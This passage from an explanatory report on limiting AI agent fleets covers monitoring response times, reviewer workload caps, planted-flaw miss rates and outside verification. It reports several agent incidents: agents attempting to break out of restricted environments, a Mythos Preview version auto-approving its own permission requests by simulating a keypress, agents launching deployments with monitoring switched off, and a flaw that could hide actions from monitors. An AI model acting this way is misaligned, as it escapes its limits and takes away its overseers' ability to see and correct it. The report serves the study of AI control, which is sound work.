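OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Meeting both targets gives a response time of about an hour, as in stages 2 and 3 of the example. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers.

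OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments, and that the company fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. It also resumed internal use of its most advanced models that day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

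| Limit | Use of the model | Permissions | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 24-hour test | Small test group only | No general use in agent tools | No change |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Stopped, then limited | Monitor can pause a session | More practice at remembering instructions |
| OpenAI after the July attack | Stopped where models could run code or reach the internet, then restored case by case | Stronger isolation | Two-week pause, longer for the largest run |
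| OpenAI after the September incident | Stopped until 1 October | No internet access during training | Stopped until 1 October |

OpenAI has since made staged release a general rule. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders get access. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

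None of these accounts gives a maximum speed or number of copies, although monitors slowed some work by interrupting it. The companies limited copies indirectly, by controlling who could use a model and for what. We therefore don't know how well a numerical cap would work in practice.

### Limits that depend on the reviewers

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents, or add reviewers. If 2,500 items arrive each day and 100 reviewers can check a total of 2,000, the developer could run every agent at 80% of its speed, pause agents that produce 500 of the items, or add 25 reviewers. Because waiting times increase even before reviewers are fully busy, a limit of perhaps 1,800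 items a day would be more sensible.

Reviewers can also keep a queue short by approving items they haven't read. Reid and colleagues therefore want organisations to track how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule an agent, and how many planted errors they catch. They also suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what they catch given enough time. A large difference would mean the fleet is too big for its reviewers. If reviewers miss the same errors either way, shrinking the fleet won't help them catch more errors.

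Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures that developers could report to governments. The first is the share of deliberately planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people catch. Suppose a developer plants 200 flaws. The monitors flag 180, of which reviewers recognise 150 as flaws, and staff notice 4 of the other 20 in ordinary code review. The remaining 46 give a miss rate of 23%. US clinical laboratories already face similar tests, in which they must process samples without being told the known results. The true miss rate is probably higher than measured, since people and AI models may both behave differently when they suspect a test.

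The second measure is the time from an agent's action until people have reviewed and fixed the problem. In the surge of 5,000 flags described earlier, staff reviewing 50 a week would need 100 weeks, and the average flag would wait almost a year. To clear them all in one week, staff would have to work a hundred times as fast. A workload limit could instead pause the agents whenever more flags are waiting than staff can review in a day. At 50 reviews a week, or ten per working day, the limit would take effect at the eleventh flag.

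Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could also use a lengthening delay to decide when to intervene. Two proposed US laws, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Secretary of Commerce and the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers. But companies might respond to long delays by letting AI agents resolve flags by themselves. That would make the delay look shorter, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

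### Would developers keep to such limits?

A developer that limits how fast its new model runs or how many copies it runs may fall behind competitors that don't. By Amdahl's law, the more of its work a company has automated, the more it gains by removing the next human step. Pistillo and colleagues add that AI companies expect an early lead to last once models help build their successors.

A limit may reduce progress by less than the output figures suggest. With a severe parallelisation penalty (λ = 0.4), a company that runs a tenth of the copies still makes 40% of the progress. A limit could save time if it prevented an incident that would force a longer stop. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra's release slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". However, nobody knows whether a smaller fleet would have prevented that attack, and a company that expects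 to avoid such incidents without a limit has little reason to accept one.

Agents can also start copies that nobody has counted. Anthropic describes an early version of Mythos Preview that started a second agent and wrote a program that simulated a keypress to approve its permission requests. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

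Reid and colleagues recommend that the platform itself cap how many agents can run and how often they can call the model. They also recommend that agents shut down automatically after a set time, and that when an agent stops, any agents it started should stop too. Every copy needs chips to write tokens, so a developer can count copies at its servers instead of relying on agents or staff to register them. The count would miss copies running elsewhere on stolen weights. A cap on one model also doesn't limit the developer's other models, which could run on the chips freed by the cap.

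Limits can also delay useful safety research. OpenAI acknowledges that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It reduced the harm by moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. A developer with a cap could similarly reserve some of its agents for this work, but it would still have to review them, because agents that help test the next model are well placed to hide its faults.

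A related problem, raised by Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, is that a small fleet may not do enough work to reveal rare failures. A developer could run many more copies on replayed tasks in a closed environment while keeping the fleet with real permissions small. Reid and colleagues recommend starting such tests with few agents and few possible actions, then adding more as the controls are shown to work. This approach requires that the agents cannot get out of the closed environment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be confined to one.

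If all the leading developers accepted the same limits, none would fall behind the others by observing them. Pistillo and colleagues cite several recent calls from company leaders and independent researchers to pace AI development, including *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In November they still described pacing as a proposal, and argued that governments know too little about what happens inside the companies to carry it out adequately. OpenAI said that month that it was pacing its own models and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but this was its own decision, and it could reverse it without asking anyone else.

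A joint limit would also need outside inspectors. METR originally planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety as part of its assessment of the company, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped midway through the project. Inspectors could probably count chips more easily than copies. But a limit on chips mainly restricts total output, and a developer could still use its share to run a few very fast copies, which would leave people the least time to respond.
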